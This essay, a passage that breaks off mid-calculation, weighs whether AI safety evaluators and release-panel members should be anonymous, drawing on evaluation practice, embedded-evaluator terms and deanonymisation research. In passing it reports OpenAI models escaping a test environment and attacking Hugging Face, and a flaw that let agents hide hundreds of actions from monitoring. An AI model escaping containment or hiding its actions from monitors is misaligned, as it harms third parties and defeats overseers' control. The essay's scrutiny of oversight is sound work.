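# Should AI safety evaluators and release-panel members be anonymous? Impartiality and accountability

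## Who evaluates AI models, who decides on release, and whose names are public

An AI safety evaluator tests AI models for dangerous abilities or behaviour, or reviews the safety practices of the companies that build them. Evaluators work for developers, outside organisations and governments. Their findings inform release panels. A release panel is any group that decides, or formally advises on, whether a developer may deploy a model. It may be an internal committee, a board committee or a group of outsiders.

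Developers, governments and the public all have reasons to put pressure on evaluators and release-panel members, because an unfavourable finding can delay a product on which a developer has spent heavily, and a favourable one can let through a model that later does harm. Anonymity is one possible defence. The decision is made public, but some or all audiences do not learn who made it. Some courts protect jurors in this way, and many journals protect referees. But anonymity reduces accountability, because people who do not know who made a judgement cannot question that person or look into their interests. Whether the protection justifies this loss depends partly on how evaluators and panels work, and on how much the public already knows about who they are.

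### From a test to a release decision

Evaluators typically give a model a series of questions or scenarios and analyse its responses, as NPR's *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe* explains. Some tests measure what the model can do, for instance in hacking or biology. Others look for unwanted conduct, such as lying or doing things nobody asked it to do. Evaluators may also examine the company's safety procedures rather than the model. If a model is very capable in a dangerous field, its developer may make it refuse certain tasks for the general public. If it misbehaves, the developer may disclose this or postpone the release. Patricia Paskov of the AI Verification and Evaluation Research Institute described the process to NPR as a cycle in which developers test, fix and test again before they decide.

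AI companies do most of the evaluation of their models themselves. Frontier Model Forum (2025), an association of leading developers, describes two stages run by internal teams: a capability assessment, which establishes what the model could do, and a mitigations assessment, which examines the safeguards. Outsiders may confirm or supplement either stage where the developer thinks it appropriate.

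Outsiders' contributions vary widely. OpenAI's *Strengthening our safety ecosystem with external testing* (2025) distinguishes independent evaluations, in which an outside team applies its own methods to an early version of a model, from reviews of the company's methods and from "probing" by subject-matter experts. A reviewer's role can be limited, as it was for gpt-oss, a model whose weights anyone can download. OpenAI wanted to know whether a malicious user could retrain the model until it became dangerous in biology or hacking. It ran the retraining experiments itself, shared the results with outside assessors over several weeks, and collected their recommendations. It then changed parts of the procedure, recorded which recommendations it had adopted, and gave reasons for rejecting the others. In the expert probing of GPT-5 and ChatGPT Agent, a panel of specialists tried their own biological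 scenarios on a version of the model that refuses nothing, and scored how much it would help an expert like themselves compared with a novice.

Outside evaluators seldom control the conditions of their work. *Expanding External Access to Frontier AI Models for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues, January 2026) reports that developers often restrict evaluators to "black-box" access, meaning that they can query a model and read its answers but cannot inspect its internal workings. Evaluators also have little time. Apollo Research, a group that tests for deceptive behaviour, and the UK government's AI institute each had less than a week to test Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5. Any case for naming evaluators has to account for these limits, because a named evaluator would be publicly accountable for a judgement made with only the time and access the developer allowed.

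Developers decide whether to release their models. OpenAI describes outside assessments as evidence that helps inform deployment, and gives the assessors no vote. *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* (Charnock, Williams and colleagues, 2026) recommends that evaluators take serious or unresolved concerns to oversight bodies such as OpenAI's Safety and Security Committee and Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust. It also recommends that each developer make one senior employee formally accountable for reviewing the findings and overseeing the response.

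In July 2026, OpenAI's models escaped a test environment and attacked Hugging Face, a platform that hosts open AI models, raising questions about who is responsible in practice. According to the campaign group Not For Private Gain (2026), OpenAI employees decided at each step how to test a model of unknown capability, whether and how to supervise it, and how quickly to resume after a partial repair. The group concludes that the nonprofit that controls OpenAI's safety decisions must answer for them. This is institutional accountability, in which an organisation answers for a judgement whether or not outsiders know which individuals made it.

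### Outside groups and government institutes

The best-known outside evaluator is METR (Model Evaluation and Threat Research), an American nonprofit that measures how well AI systems carry out long tasks without human help. Business Standard's *What is METR, the US-based nonprofit evaluating frontier AI systems?* reports that Beth Barnes, who had worked at OpenAI and DeepMind, founded it in 2022. SecureBio, also a nonprofit, tests what models know about biology. Redwood Research studies the risk that humans lose control of AI systems, and Transluce, another research nonprofit, examines both models and the tests that developers run on them.

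Andrew Freedman, who leads the nonprofit Fathom, told NPR that the field consists of a few dozen organisations worldwide. Robin Bloomfield, a founder of the British safety consultancy Adelard, said that people with the necessary expertise will probably have crossed paths with the companies during their careers. Evaluators can also have financial ties to developers. OpenAI offers to pay all its outside assessors regardless of the result, though some decline. METR takes no payment for its risk assessments, according to its *Featured Research*, but developers give it access to their models and let it use them for free.

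Governments run their own testing bodies. In 2024 the US AI Safety Institute, since renamed the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), signed agreements with Anthropic and OpenAI that gave it access to major new models before and after release, as FedScoop's *OpenAI, Anthropic enter AI agreements with US AI Safety Institute* reported. OpenAI's *Working with US CAISI and UK AISI* describes its agreements with CAISI and the UK AI Security Institute as voluntary. According to Anthropic, governments add expertise in cybersecurity, intelligence analysis and threat modelling. The International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science (2026) links such bodies in nine countries and the European Union.

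The European Union may go further than voluntary agreements. Under a draft measure analysed by the Future of Life Institute (2026), a campaigning nonprofit, the European Commission's evaluations could extend to a model's weights, its hosting infrastructure, and every level of access that the provider gives its own employees. In the United States, NPR reported in the autumn of 2026 that no law required third-party evaluation, though Charnock and Williams's paper cites one legal duty, under Illinois's SB 315, for large developers to hire a third party every year to audit their compliance with the act. The two accounts need not conflict, because auditing compliance differs from testing a model.

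### Evaluators inside the companies

Until 2026, outside evaluators mostly tested models without working inside the companies that developed them. An embedded evaluator works inside a developer with nearly the same access as its staff, and can therefore examine how the company monitors and restrains the models it uses internally. Charnock and colleagues date the first such exercise to March 2026, when one METR employee spent three weeks attacking part of Anthropic's system for monitoring its AI agents and found several previously unknown weaknesses. That summer, METR and Redwood Research spent six days at OpenAI's offices investigating the Hugging Face attack.

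A separate pilot at OpenAI, from 21 July to 11 August, tested the company's monitoring system. The Straits Times' *External evaluators find flaws in OpenAI’s AI monitoring system in pilot review* reported that METR and Redwood each sent one researcher. OpenAI staff accompanied both researchers on site, and the devices the researchers used never left the premises. Among other flaws, the researchers found a method agents could have used to hide hundreds of actions from monitoring. OpenAI received a 61-page report, while the public received a broad summary. The evaluators could not independently disclose what OpenAI had redacted.

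In September Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, committed his company to hosting embedded evaluators, and Sam Altman of OpenAI promised independent evaluators "employee-like access". The AI Evaluator Forum, an industry group, responded on 18 September with an open letter that more than 100 people signed. The AI Evaluator Forum's *Minimum Conditions for Embedding Evaluators* (2026) sets five conditions:

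- Evaluators should be independent of the developer, keep full editorial control and disclose conflicts of interest. Developers should not own or govern the evaluating organisation, have other significant commercial business with it, or make any reward depend on its findings.
- Each developer should embed several organisations with different expertise, and let them report where they disagree with one another or with company staff.
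- Evaluators should be open about their methods, findings, access and terms. They should be able to reach the company's board directly, and developers should limit redactions to a short list of protected interests and a fixed period.
- Developers should not retaliate against evaluators for unflattering conclusions, whether by lawsuit or by loss of funding.
- Evaluators should have the same access as highly privileged employees, including candid one-to-one conversations with staff, with exceptions for the data of customers and other third parties.

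The letter cites a standard, AEF-1, as an example of how to write such conditions down. METR (2025), whose staff contributed to the standard, says it covers the independence, access and transparency of third-party evaluations. Under the standard, evaluators should have enough technical access to assess the particular features under test. It also includes a list of questions about working conditions and conflicts of interest, which SecureBio answered for GPT-6 Astra, OpenAI's flagship model. NPR reports that, according to the standard's guidance, an independent evaluation often needs at least 20 business days. OpenAI had agreed to five, and SecureBio reported that it received four. Readers can learn from this how hurried the work was, which is useful whether or not the evaluators' names are public.

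At the end of September the heads of OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, SpaceXAI and Nvidia signed a document at the White House that included a voluntary pledge to work with "an independent external auditor or evaluator" on their safety practices.

Anthropic published its own terms on 15 October. Six METR employees now have company hardware, office space and roughly the same access to internal systems as Anthropic's risk assessment teams, according to Reuters' *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push*. They cannot see customer data, legally privileged information or the architecture of the models. Anthropic withholds the architecture because the evaluators may also work for other companies and it fears leaks, according to Clubic's more detailed French report, *Six évaluateurs indépendants s’installent chez Anthropic*. For similar reasons, the six work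 separately even from METR colleagues who collaborate with Anthropic on other projects.

Anthropic cannot veto what METR publishes about risks, incidents or company practice. It can require redactions only within narrow categories that the two sides agreed in advance, and METR can say publicly that it thinks a redaction is excessive, as long as it does not reveal the redacted content. These rights belong to the highest of three tiers. In the lowest tier, evaluators carry out narrow investigations with whatever access Anthropic chooses to give them, and they need its approval to publish. In the middle tier, they get more information and can publish without approval, subject to redactions they can dispute. The top tier adds the near-employee access, and METR is so far the only evaluator in it. SecureBio began in the lowest tier by reviewing the chapter on chemical and biological weapons in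 Anthropic's August risk report.

Anthropic is also working with the consulting firm Accenture and its AI business Faculty. Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue* describes Accenture as Anthropic's first embedded evaluator and notes that Anthropic pays for the work directly. According to Clubic, Anthropic says the state or a dedicated fund should eventually pay.

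OpenAI followed on 16 November with announcements about four organisations: Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire, a company that studies the internal workings of models. *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, by the newsletter writer thezvi, reproduces much of the announcements. Apollo has a team of six at OpenAI for four months to examine whether models could covertly work against their developers' intentions. METR will look for misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest training run of its kind. Transluce has six weeks to judge the quality of OpenAI's alignment tests and cannot publish results about models that OpenAI uses only internally. Goodfire's findings will go mainly to OpenAI's own researchers.

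These terms are stricter than Anthropic's. Apollo may not publish what it learns in conversation with employees unless OpenAI formally attests to it or Apollo can confirm it independently, though Apollo may report that OpenAI refused to attest. Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) reported that if an employee whom OpenAI has not approved in advance approaches the assessors, they must involve the company before any substantive conversation. Sydney Von Arx, founder of the research group Nightingale, told the broadcaster that none of the assessors could read OpenAI's internal messages. OpenAI replied that no standards yet exist for embedded assessment and that it expects to deepen the relationships.

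OpenAI and Transluce also plan a second assessment in early 2027, for which Transluce would receive information on how test results inform release decisions. The plan suggests that even embedded evaluators do not yet routinely receive this information. Other developers have so far offered more general support. Elon Musk of xAI and Satya Nadella of Microsoft spoke in favour of embedded evaluation, and Google and Meta are bound by the same voluntary White House pledge as the other developers.

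### Whose names are public

Organisations that test models are usually easy to identify. On its external testing page, OpenAI names METR, SecureBio, Apollo Research and Irregular, and says it includes summaries of outside assessments in its system cards, the reports that developers publish with new models. The page does not name the specialists on OpenAI's biology panel. Outsiders normally cannot read the contracts either. Under the excerpts that OpenAI has published, the terms of the agreement are confidential and an assessor needs OpenAI's written approval before publishing.

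Evaluating organisations also publish criticism under their own names, so readers who doubt it know which institution to challenge. In May 2026, METR (2026) published a review of Anthropic's February risk report and found that the report did not adequately support its conclusion. METR's criticisms included the sample size and framing of a staff survey that Anthropic had relied on.

The leaders and spokespeople of these groups are public figures within their field. Barnes and METR's president, Chris Painter, give interviews. Staff of METR, SecureBio and Transluce signed the Forum's letter under their own names, in a personal capacity. Individual testers are less visible, and whether they are named varies. METR's account of its March pilot names the employee who worked at Anthropic. Press reports of the later exercises give only the number of people involved, which was one researcher from each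 organisation in OpenAI's summer pilot and six METR staff at Anthropic.

None of the Forum's five conditions requires evaluators to be named individually. The letter requires transparency about methods, access and terms, and its specific rules on conflicts of interest apply to organisations. METR has gone somewhat further. In a report that NPR quotes, it disclosed that some of the staff and collaborators on a project "have close personal relationships with AI company staff". This reveals a possible conflict of interest within the team without identifying the people involved.

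AI safety experts sign their work when they summarise evidence. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* lists its writers and advisers with their affiliations, including Charlotte Stix of Apollo Research. But the report makes no decisions about particular models, so its contributors face less concentrated pressure than someone whose finding could delay a launch.

It is less clear whether government bodies name their evaluators. FedScoop's report on the American agreements names the US institute's director at the time, Elizabeth Kelly, but none of its testers. The UK AI Security Institute has summarised a Canadian paper on what evaluators should share, which favours disclosing the purpose and method of a test but keeping hazardous datasets and techniques for defeating safeguards secret. These recommendations cover the content of tests and do not settle whether the British and American institutes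 credit individual testers, or how the EU's scientific panel, a group of independent experts that advises on enforcing the EU's AI law, treats its members' names.

Release panels are even harder to assess. The public accounts of testing at OpenAI and Anthropic describe no panel whose members are formally anonymous, but this is weak evidence that none exists, because those accounts concern evaluators and were not meant to list committee members. An outsider can know that the Safety and Security Committee or the Long-Term Benefit Trust exists without knowing which managers recommended a given release.

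Embedded evaluators cannot be anonymous to the developer whose models they evaluate. Developers worry that evaluators will carry trade secrets to rivals, and Charnock and Williams's paper proposes to address this by vetting evaluators, supervising their activity and imposing cooling-off periods before they can work elsewhere. All of these measures require the developer to know who the evaluators are. The six METR staff at Anthropic have desks and company computers there, so Anthropic knows their identities even where the public does not.

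## What anonymity means: hidden from whom, how much, and for how long

An evaluator can be anonymous to the public but well known to the developer, as the METR staff at Anthropic are. *Sunlight Is the Best Disinfectant—Or Is It?*, a 2021 paper by the legal scholars Zamir and Engel, describes anonymity as a set of separate choices. An institution can choose which details to withhold, from which audiences and for how long. It can also publish the reasons for a decision without naming the people who made it.

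### Audience, details, duration and reasons

Complete secrecy is rare. A journal editor knows who refereed a paper even though its author does not, and members of a committee know one another. To protect jurors, some American courts have withheld their names from the public alone, and others from the defendant as well. In one Nebraska case the defence lawyer received information about the jurors but could not pass it to anyone, including his client.

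An evaluator's identity could be hidden from the developer whose model is being tested, rival developers, governments or the public. Michelin's inspectors hide their identity from the restaurants they judge, and an AI evaluator could do something similar by using an ordinary customer account once a model is on sale. Before release, only the developer can grant access, so it will normally know at least which organisation is testing. Members of an outside release panel could be harder for the developer to identify. If a government appointed the panel and passed the documents to it, the developer would not need to know who read them. A committee of the developer's own staff can be anonymous to the public and to colleagues elsewhere in the company, but not to the managers who appointed it.

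Courts also differ in how much they withhold. Some have concealed jurors' names, addresses and workplaces, and one also concealed the names and workplaces of their spouses. Another let the defendants learn only jurors' surnames, counties of residence and types of employment. An evaluating organisation could publish its testers' qualifications, past employers and shareholdings but leave out their names. METR did a little of this when it disclosed that some people on a project were close to AI company staff. A panel could state that it included two biologists and a security engineer. Readers can use such details to judge whether testers and panel members were competent and independent, but also to identify them.

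Anonymity can also be temporary. The World Health Organization kept the names of its emergency committee secret during the 2009 influenza pandemic and released them when the committee had finished its work. A federal court in Massachusetts disclosed jurors' names seven days after a verdict, while an appeals court in another case refused a press request for juror information after the trial. As of 2021, S&P Dow Jones Indices did not name even the chair of the committee that decides which companies belong to the S&P 500 share index.

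Zamir and Engel warn that protection often has to outlast the decision, because retaliation and rewards can come later. An evaluator who tests a model in March might apply for a job with its developer in September. A standing panel may never have a safe time to name its members, because members named after one model's release will be exposed when they consider the next model.

Publishing the reasons for a decision preserves some accountability. In Zamir and Engel's example, a government could explain why officials chose one vaccine over another in a pandemic without identifying the officials. The organisation would still have to answer for the choice. This may work better for evaluators than for panels. Much of an evaluation report is methods and results, which other testers with the same access could check even if the report were unsigned. A release decision also depends on how panel members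 weigh risks against benefits, so outsiders have more reason to question them in person.

### Secret votes, secret findings and double-blind tests

Several other arrangements also involve secrecy, but they hide different things.

| Arrangement | What outsiders know | What stays hidden |
|---|---|---|
| Anonymity | The judgement | Who made it |
| Secret voting | The members and the result | How each member voted |
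| Confidential findings | Who did the work | Some or all of what they found |
| Pseudonym | All the judgements made under one invented name | The person who uses the name |
| Double-blind model test | Who tested which model | The test questions, from the developer, and the model's weights, from the evaluator |

Skopek (2014), in *Anonymity, the Production of Goods, and Institutional Design*, argued that legal writers have often mistaken anonymity for an aspect of privacy. Privacy in this sense conceals information about a known person, while anonymity conceals the person behind known information.

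Naming evaluators and publishing their reports are separate reforms. The public knew which organisations had run OpenAI's summer monitoring pilot but saw only a summary of their report. Naming the two researchers would not have revealed the rest of the report, and OpenAI could have released it in full without naming them.

Unlike one-off anonymity, a pseudonym lets readers see an assessor's track record. If "Assessor 12" had approved five models and two of them later caused harm, readers could take that into account the next time. But because all the assessor's writings carry the same label, a single slip would reveal who wrote all of them.

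"Double-blind" is the term most likely to mislead. In academic publishing it means that referees and authors do not know one another's names. *Piloting the world's first double-blind AI evaluations* (Isaac, Messing and Lum, August 2026) uses it for a test by Google DeepMind and several partners that concealed no one's identity. The test was meant to address a different problem. When an evaluator sends questions to a developer's system, the developer may see them, and they may end up in training data and inflate the model's later scores. The developer could hand over the model instead, but would then risk losing its most valuable property.

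Trask, Messing and colleagues (2026), in *Double Blind Evals*, explain how the pilot dealt with both risks:

1. The two sides use a secure enclave, a processor that encrypts everything in its memory so that even the company hosting it cannot read the contents.
2. The chip signs a digital fingerprint of the software it is running. Each side checks the fingerprint before sending anything.
3. Each side uploads its material and reviews the other's code. Either can black out secret passages if those passages use only functions from an agreed list, none of which can send data out.
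4. Once both sides approve, the enclave runs the test and releases the results to whichever side they have agreed should receive them.

The AI Verification and Evaluation Research Institute (AVERI) tested Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite in this way, using questions that no model had ever processed. Singapore's AI safety institute then ran its own questions about content that would be harmful in Singapore. OpenMined, the nonprofit that wrote the software, reports in *PySyft used for first double-blind evaluation of a proprietary, frontier-class AI model* that neither evaluator could see the model's weights, and Google DeepMind could see neither the questions nor the answers. The protection still required some trust in Google, because its engineers could not make all of the model's code available for inspection and its own service verified the chip's signature.

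The people involved, however, were identified. The technical report lists four AVERI employees and one from the Singapore institute among its authors. It also says that legal agreements and code review took more effort than the computing, and both are hard to arrange between parties who do not know each other.

Work on the "privacy" of evaluators can cause the same confusion. Bucknall, Trager and Osborne (2025), in *Ensuring mutual privacy is necessary for effective external evaluation*, use the word mainly for test questions and methods. They define a privacy problem as one where one side needs information that the other wants to keep to itself, and a mutual privacy problem as one where this is true in both directions. They also note that when evaluators work through a system the developer hosts, the developer could in principle watch everything they do. A tester with a distinctive method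 might therefore be recognisable from the tests alone, in which case hiding the questions would also help to hide the tester's identity.

### Borderline cases

Withholding an embedded evaluator's name from the public may give them some protection from angry strangers, but none from the developer, who knows who they are. Calling such a person "anonymous" without adding "to the public" would be misleading.

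Publications often name an organisation but not its staff. Google DeepMind (2025) credits Apollo Research, Vaultis and Dreadnode with testing its models, including Gemini 3, and says its Responsibility and Safety Council reviews safety assessments, without naming any individual. This fits the definition of anonymity, since readers know which institution is responsible but not who did the work. But the names may only have been left out. Unless someone has decided to protect them, a tester may list the project on a CV or mention it at a conference. Naming the organisation also makes its staff easier to identify. If its website lists 30 staff and six of them did the testing, each has a one-in-five chance of having taken part, before any further clues.

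If a named panel votes in secret and then announces that all seven members voted for release, everyone knows how each of them voted. *Secrecy and Verifiability* (2026), an introduction to electronic voting, allows for this in its definition of ballot secrecy, which says a vote should stay secret unless someone can deduce it from the result and what they already know about the other votes.

Kuriwaki, Lewis and Morse (2023), in *Privacy Violations in Election Results*, worked out how often unanimity exposes voters. Suppose that N people vote independently and each has a probability w₁ of choosing the first option, w₂ of choosing the second, and so on. The expected number of people whose votes the result reveals is

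E[R] = N × (w₁ᴺ + w₂ᴺ + …)

The term in brackets is the chance of a unanimous result, which shrinks quickly as the group grows. With a 70–30 split of opinion, the expected number of exposed voters falls below 0.01 once the group has more than about 22 members. In Maricopa County, Arizona, publishing every ballot from the 2020 election would have revealed at least one choice for each of 3,492 voters, or 0.17% of about 2.09 million.

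Release panels are much smaller than electorates. With seven members who each have a 70% chance of voting for release, the same formula gives a chance of about 8% that the vote is unanimous. If each has a 90% chance, it is about 48%. The true figures are probably higher, because members read the same evidence and discuss it, so their votes are not independent.

Even a split vote reveals something about how individual members voted. After a 6–1 result, the lone dissenter knows how all the others voted, and an outsider can give each member a six-in-seven chance of having sided with the majority. A panel can reveal less by announcing only the outcome. If it decides by simple majority, outsiders can infer from an approval only that at least four of the seven members were in favour. But any approval still reveals every vote if the rules require unanimity for release.

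If the panel's members are anonymous as well, they have a second layer of protection. A unanimous verdict reveals how all seven voted, but outsiders cannot name them. If a member's name later comes out, outsiders will also know how that person voted. Zamir and Engel point out that secret voting also prevents members from holding one another to account, because they do not know how their colleagues voted.

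### Identifying a member from a roster of 60

The candidate pool is everyone who could be the anonymous person, given what an outsider knows. Suppose a panel of seven is drawn at random from a public roster of 60 experts. Before the panel publishes anything, each expert has a 7 in 60 (11.7%) chance of being on it.

Now suppose that the panel's report shows that one member is a virologist, and that the roster includes three virologists. If the panel has exactly one virologist, each of the three has a one-in-three chance of being on it. If it may have more than one, each has a chance of about 37%. Disclosing that one professional detail roughly triples each virologist's chance of being on the panel, even though the report names no one.

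Rules against conflicts of interest can narrow the pool further. If 12 people on the roster have worked for the developer and the rules exclude them, the starting chance for everyone else rises to 7 in 48, or 14.6%. If one of the 12 is a virologist, the two remaining virologists each have at least an even chance of being the one on the panel. If the report then mentions experience in a government laboratory and only one of them has it, that person is identified. An outsider could deduce all of this from public CVs.

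Details that seem harmless separately can identify someone when combined. *Large-scale online deanonymization with LLMs* (Lermen, Swanson and colleagues, 2026) cites an older finding by Latanya Sweeney that postcode, date of birth and gender were enough to single out 87% of Americans. Far fewer people work in AI safety, and Zamir and Engel note that when few people have the necessary expertise, an author can sometimes recognise a referee from the content of the review, even if the journal reveals nothing else.

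An outsider can also apply pressure without knowing exactly who is on the panel. Someone who wants to influence the panel's virologist has only three people to approach, and an email to all 60 people on the roster will reach every panel member. The protection therefore depends on how difficult or risky it would be to approach the whole pool. It is stronger against bribery, which would be hard to keep quiet among 60 people, than against threats, which would be easy to send to everyone.

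### Leaks, writing style and legal orders

Anonymity can also fail because someone reveals a name. Decision-makers have a motive to identify themselves if they expect a reward from the side they favoured. Zamir and Engel think this is less likely when the losing side is equally able to retaliate, because the loser might also learn the name. They cite a case in which someone bribed a supposedly anonymous juror, but they expect most people to respect confidentiality, partly out of professional habit. Names can also leak by accident, as those of conference reviewers did in 2025. The risk of a mistake grows with the number of administrators, lawyers and colleagues who know the names.

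The published text may itself identify its author. Lermen and colleagues gave AI agents partly redacted interviews in which scientists discussed their work, and asked the agents to identify the scientists by searching the web. Of 33 people who had discussed their past research, the agents appeared to identify nine correctly and two wrongly, and gave no answer for the other 22. The researchers had to check the matches by hand and could not be sure of the true rate. In another experiment, the agents identified 226 of 338 users of the forum Hacker News after the researchers removed direct identifiers from their profiles. Those users had publicly linked their accounts to their real identities, so they were probably easier to find than people who try to stay anonymous. Each search cost between one and four dollars.

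These results apply only partly to evaluators. An evaluation report contains less about its author's life than an interview or years of forum posts. But the agents in these experiments had the whole web to search, whereas someone trying to identify a panel member might have only 60 names to consider. Lermen and colleagues stress that a smaller pool makes the task easier, since even a random guess between two candidates is right half the time.

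A report's writing style, as well as its content, can help identify its author. *Assessing Deanonymization Risks with Stylometry-Assisted LLM Agent* (2026) presents an AI agent that uses style, subject matter and outside searches to infer who wrote a news article. The agent can also suggest rewrites that make the author harder to recognise. A panel could use a similar tool before publishing, or have one editor rewrite all its reports. Neither would help if only one expert was known to make the report's argument.

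Finally, the law may require someone to hand over the names. Truth on the Market's *Right to Anonymous Speech, Part 1* (2023) describes how investigators and litigants in the United States can use subpoenas to unmask anonymous online speakers. Investigators can also use warrants. A speaker may have a contract claim against a website that promised to protect their anonymity, but probably has none against an outsider who identified them another way. The article concerns online speech, but an evaluating organisation that holds a list of its testers could also receive a subpoena.

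Government evaluators may also face public-records requests, whose outcomes are hard to predict. Kuriwaki and colleagues found that American officials disagree even about releasing anonymous ballot records. Alaska, Georgia and Maryland publish them, while officials in Indiana, Missouri and South Carolina have refused requests for them. Someone could request an AI institute's contracts or travel expenses, rather than a list of evaluators, and still learn who visited a developer in the week of a test.

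The law can protect jurors' anonymity more strongly than a private promise can. A judge can order jurors' names sealed, and California makes it a crime for court employees to knowingly disclose sealed juror details. An organisation that evaluates AI models can promise not to name its staff, but a court order may force it to break that promise.

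## How developers and governments can press evaluators, and when anonymity helps

Hiding a name is useful only if somebody would otherwise exploit it. Zamir and Engel argue that anonymity can make decisions more impartial, because outsiders cannot threaten or reward a person they cannot identify. Applied to AI evaluators and release panels, the argument has five premises:

1. Someone with a stake in the judgement wants to sway it.
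2. To do so, they must know which person to approach.
3. That person's name stays hidden from them.
4. They put pressure on individuals rather than on the organisations that employ them.
5. Hiding the name does not give freer rein to a worse bias.

There is plenty of evidence that developers have leverage over evaluators. There is much less evidence that hiding names would weaken it.

### What developers can offer and withhold

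Developers seldom need to threaten outside evaluators, because they decide who gets access to the next model. The leading AI companies largely control what evaluators assess, who does the work, who pays and what the public learns, according to *Key Institutional Considerations for Designing Effective Independent Verification Organizations* (Kalkar, Chowdhury and colleagues, 2026). *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) says that developers usually grant access to confidential information through one-off contracts whose terms the public rarely sees.

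Evaluators also worry about money. Suresh Venkatasubramanian, a computer scientist at Brown University, told CNBC (2026) that an auditor with an unfavourable report has to ask, "Is my business going to dry up?" With donations, evaluators can avoid depending on fees, but they still depend on developers for access. METR announced in August 2026 that donors had committed about $71 million over six months, compared with contributions of $13.6 million in all of 2024. It took no payment for investigating the Hugging Face attack, but it still needed OpenAI to give it access.

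*Who Can Evaluate AI Independently?* (Adan, Wiaterek and colleagues, 2026) examined this dependence in twelve African evaluation projects, recording who designed the tests and who controlled the computing power, data, funding and model access. Evaluators who designed the tests but did not control these resources had partial independence at most. The paper also cites earlier work arguing that researchers who rely on industry's infrastructure feel implicit pressure to avoid findings that could put their future access at risk. The study itself measured whether evaluators could choose, run and publish tests, and did not check whether anyone had softened the findings.

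Reuters' *Behind AI industry's call for independent reviews* (October 2026) provides more direct evidence. Two people familiar with the negotiations said that Anthropic and OpenAI had sought significant control over what embedded evaluators could publish. The companies were still asking for strict editorial control on 5 October, about three weeks after both had promised evaluators editorial independence. Anthropic's position had apparently softened by 8 October, and Reuters later reported that the company had become more open in the talks.

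Both companies disputed parts of this account. Anthropic said that evaluators it had worked with before controlled their own methods, conclusions and publications, and that it reserved a right of approval only over reports by new evaluators. OpenAI said it did not seek approval over the full text of reports. It redacts confidential information, and evaluators can disclose that it made major redactions. The companies may well sincerely fear losing trade secrets, but the information they most want to protect can also be what readers need to judge a model's risks, so even an honest redaction can weaken a report.

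METR and Redwood Research changed the structure, emphasis, clarity and tone of their report on the Hugging Face attack in response to OpenAI's comments, though they said they had removed nothing else important to their conclusions. They stood by their findings and praised the access they eventually received, but said that worry about deterring developers from inviting evaluators after future incidents had influenced how they drafted, edited and redacted the report. Leaving the researchers' names off would not have removed that worry, because a developer that disliked the report could refuse to invite the next team regardless of who wrote it.

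Evaluators can publish criticism and keep their access. METR criticised Anthropic's February risk report in May and had desks at the company by October. Channel NewsAsia reported that METR and Redwood found serious flaws in OpenAI's monitoring system, and that OpenAI told them it had fixed those that affected its production safeguards. Developers therefore do not punish every unfavourable finding, but we can't tell from these cases how many evaluators softened a report or avoided a sensitive question. Zamir and Engel point out that a cautious person may give in out of fear even if nobody intends to retaliate.

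### The dismissals at OpenAI

Around the start of October 2026, OpenAI dismissed three employees who worked on AI safety: Mikita Balesni, Tomek Korbak and Jasmine Wang. Two of them had helped investigate the Hugging Face attack, according to KJZZ's *Fired OpenAI employees question the company's commitment to safety* (2026). Balesni wrote on X that OpenAI had told him it no longer trusted him because he was speaking too much to outside safety organisations. He took this to imply that he had leaked intellectual property, which he denied.

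Korbak had been OpenAI's main technical contact for METR. In a post quoted in full in The Indian Express's *OpenAI defends firing of 3 AI safety researchers* (2026), he wrote that OpenAI told him it was firing him for how he communicated with METR, but gave no details and put nothing in writing. "To be clear, talking to METR was my job," he added. He believed the real reason was his repeated warnings that OpenAI was losing the ability to monitor what its AI agents think.

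OpenAI rejects these accounts. It said the three had broken its rules on accessing and handling sensitive information, and that an internal investigation had confirmed this. It also said it had not fired anyone for raising safety concerns, and that the misconduct went beyond sharing information with an outside organisation. According to thezvi's *OpenAI Fires Three Safety Researchers*, the company later referred to a further breach of trust that the three had not mentioned, but did not say whether it had told them what the breach was.

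Outsiders cannot tell from these statements who is right. A company can rightly dismiss people who mishandle secrets, but it can also use a genuine rule as a pretext. Balesni feared that OpenAI would use the dismissals as an excuse to cut ties with METR. OpenAI had not done so by 16 November, when it named METR as one of its embedded assessors.

Even if OpenAI's account is correct, the dismissals may make evaluators' work harder. According to CNBC, Balesni wrote that former colleagues were afraid to speak and worried that someone would search their personal phones for messages to outsiders. Evaluators who hear less from staff will probably find less, however impartial they are. Hiding the evaluators' names would not protect those staff, because their employer knows who they are. They would need a way to talk to evaluators without the company finding out.

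### What governments can do

Governments have the most direct leverage over evaluators they employ. A government can appoint the head of its testing institute, set the budget and reassign staff. It may want a domestic company's model released quickly, or welcome a finding against a company it dislikes. CNBC reported in October 2026 that President Trump had praised AI executives for their "tremendous self-policing" and signalled that he would not intervene. A tester at a federal institute might infer that the president would not welcome a finding that called for government action.

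The American institute has changed its name and director since 2024, but new administrations often replace the heads of agencies. The changes alone do not show that anyone interfered or that anyone lost a post because of a test result.

Governments can also press private evaluators by licensing them. Kalkar and colleagues list several new or proposed schemes. California's SB 813 allows a state agency to designate "independent verification organizations", expert bodies that check AI systems against safety criteria. Connecticut can select up to five such bodies for a pilot. The FRONTIER AI Act, a bill introduced in Congress in July 2026, would require the largest developers to undergo an assessment every six months by organisations licensed through the Department of Commerce. An Ohio bill would let the state revoke the licence of an evaluator that lost its independence or used obsolete methods.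 Regulators need such powers to remove bad evaluators, but an official could also use them, or merely mention them, to discourage an unwelcome finding.

A minister can replace an institute's director, and an agency can drop an evaluating organisation, without knowing who ran a test. Anonymity helps more when the pressure comes from outside the chain of command. A legislator who wants to shame a scientist, or an official in another department who wants the scientist moved, needs to know who the scientist is. The World Health Organization kept the names of its pandemic committee members secret to protect them from political as well as commercial pressure. An AI institute could similarly let only its director know who had tested a model, though the director would then face the pressure alone.

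### How likely identification has to be

Anonymity does not have to be perfect to protect someone. Suppose an evaluator has an unfavourable finding and values reporting it honestly at 50, on a scale that covers both conscience and income. If the developer identifies the author, it will retaliate, and the evaluator will lose 200. If p is the chance of identification, the expected loss is 200p, and the evaluator bends when

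200p > 50, or p > 25%.

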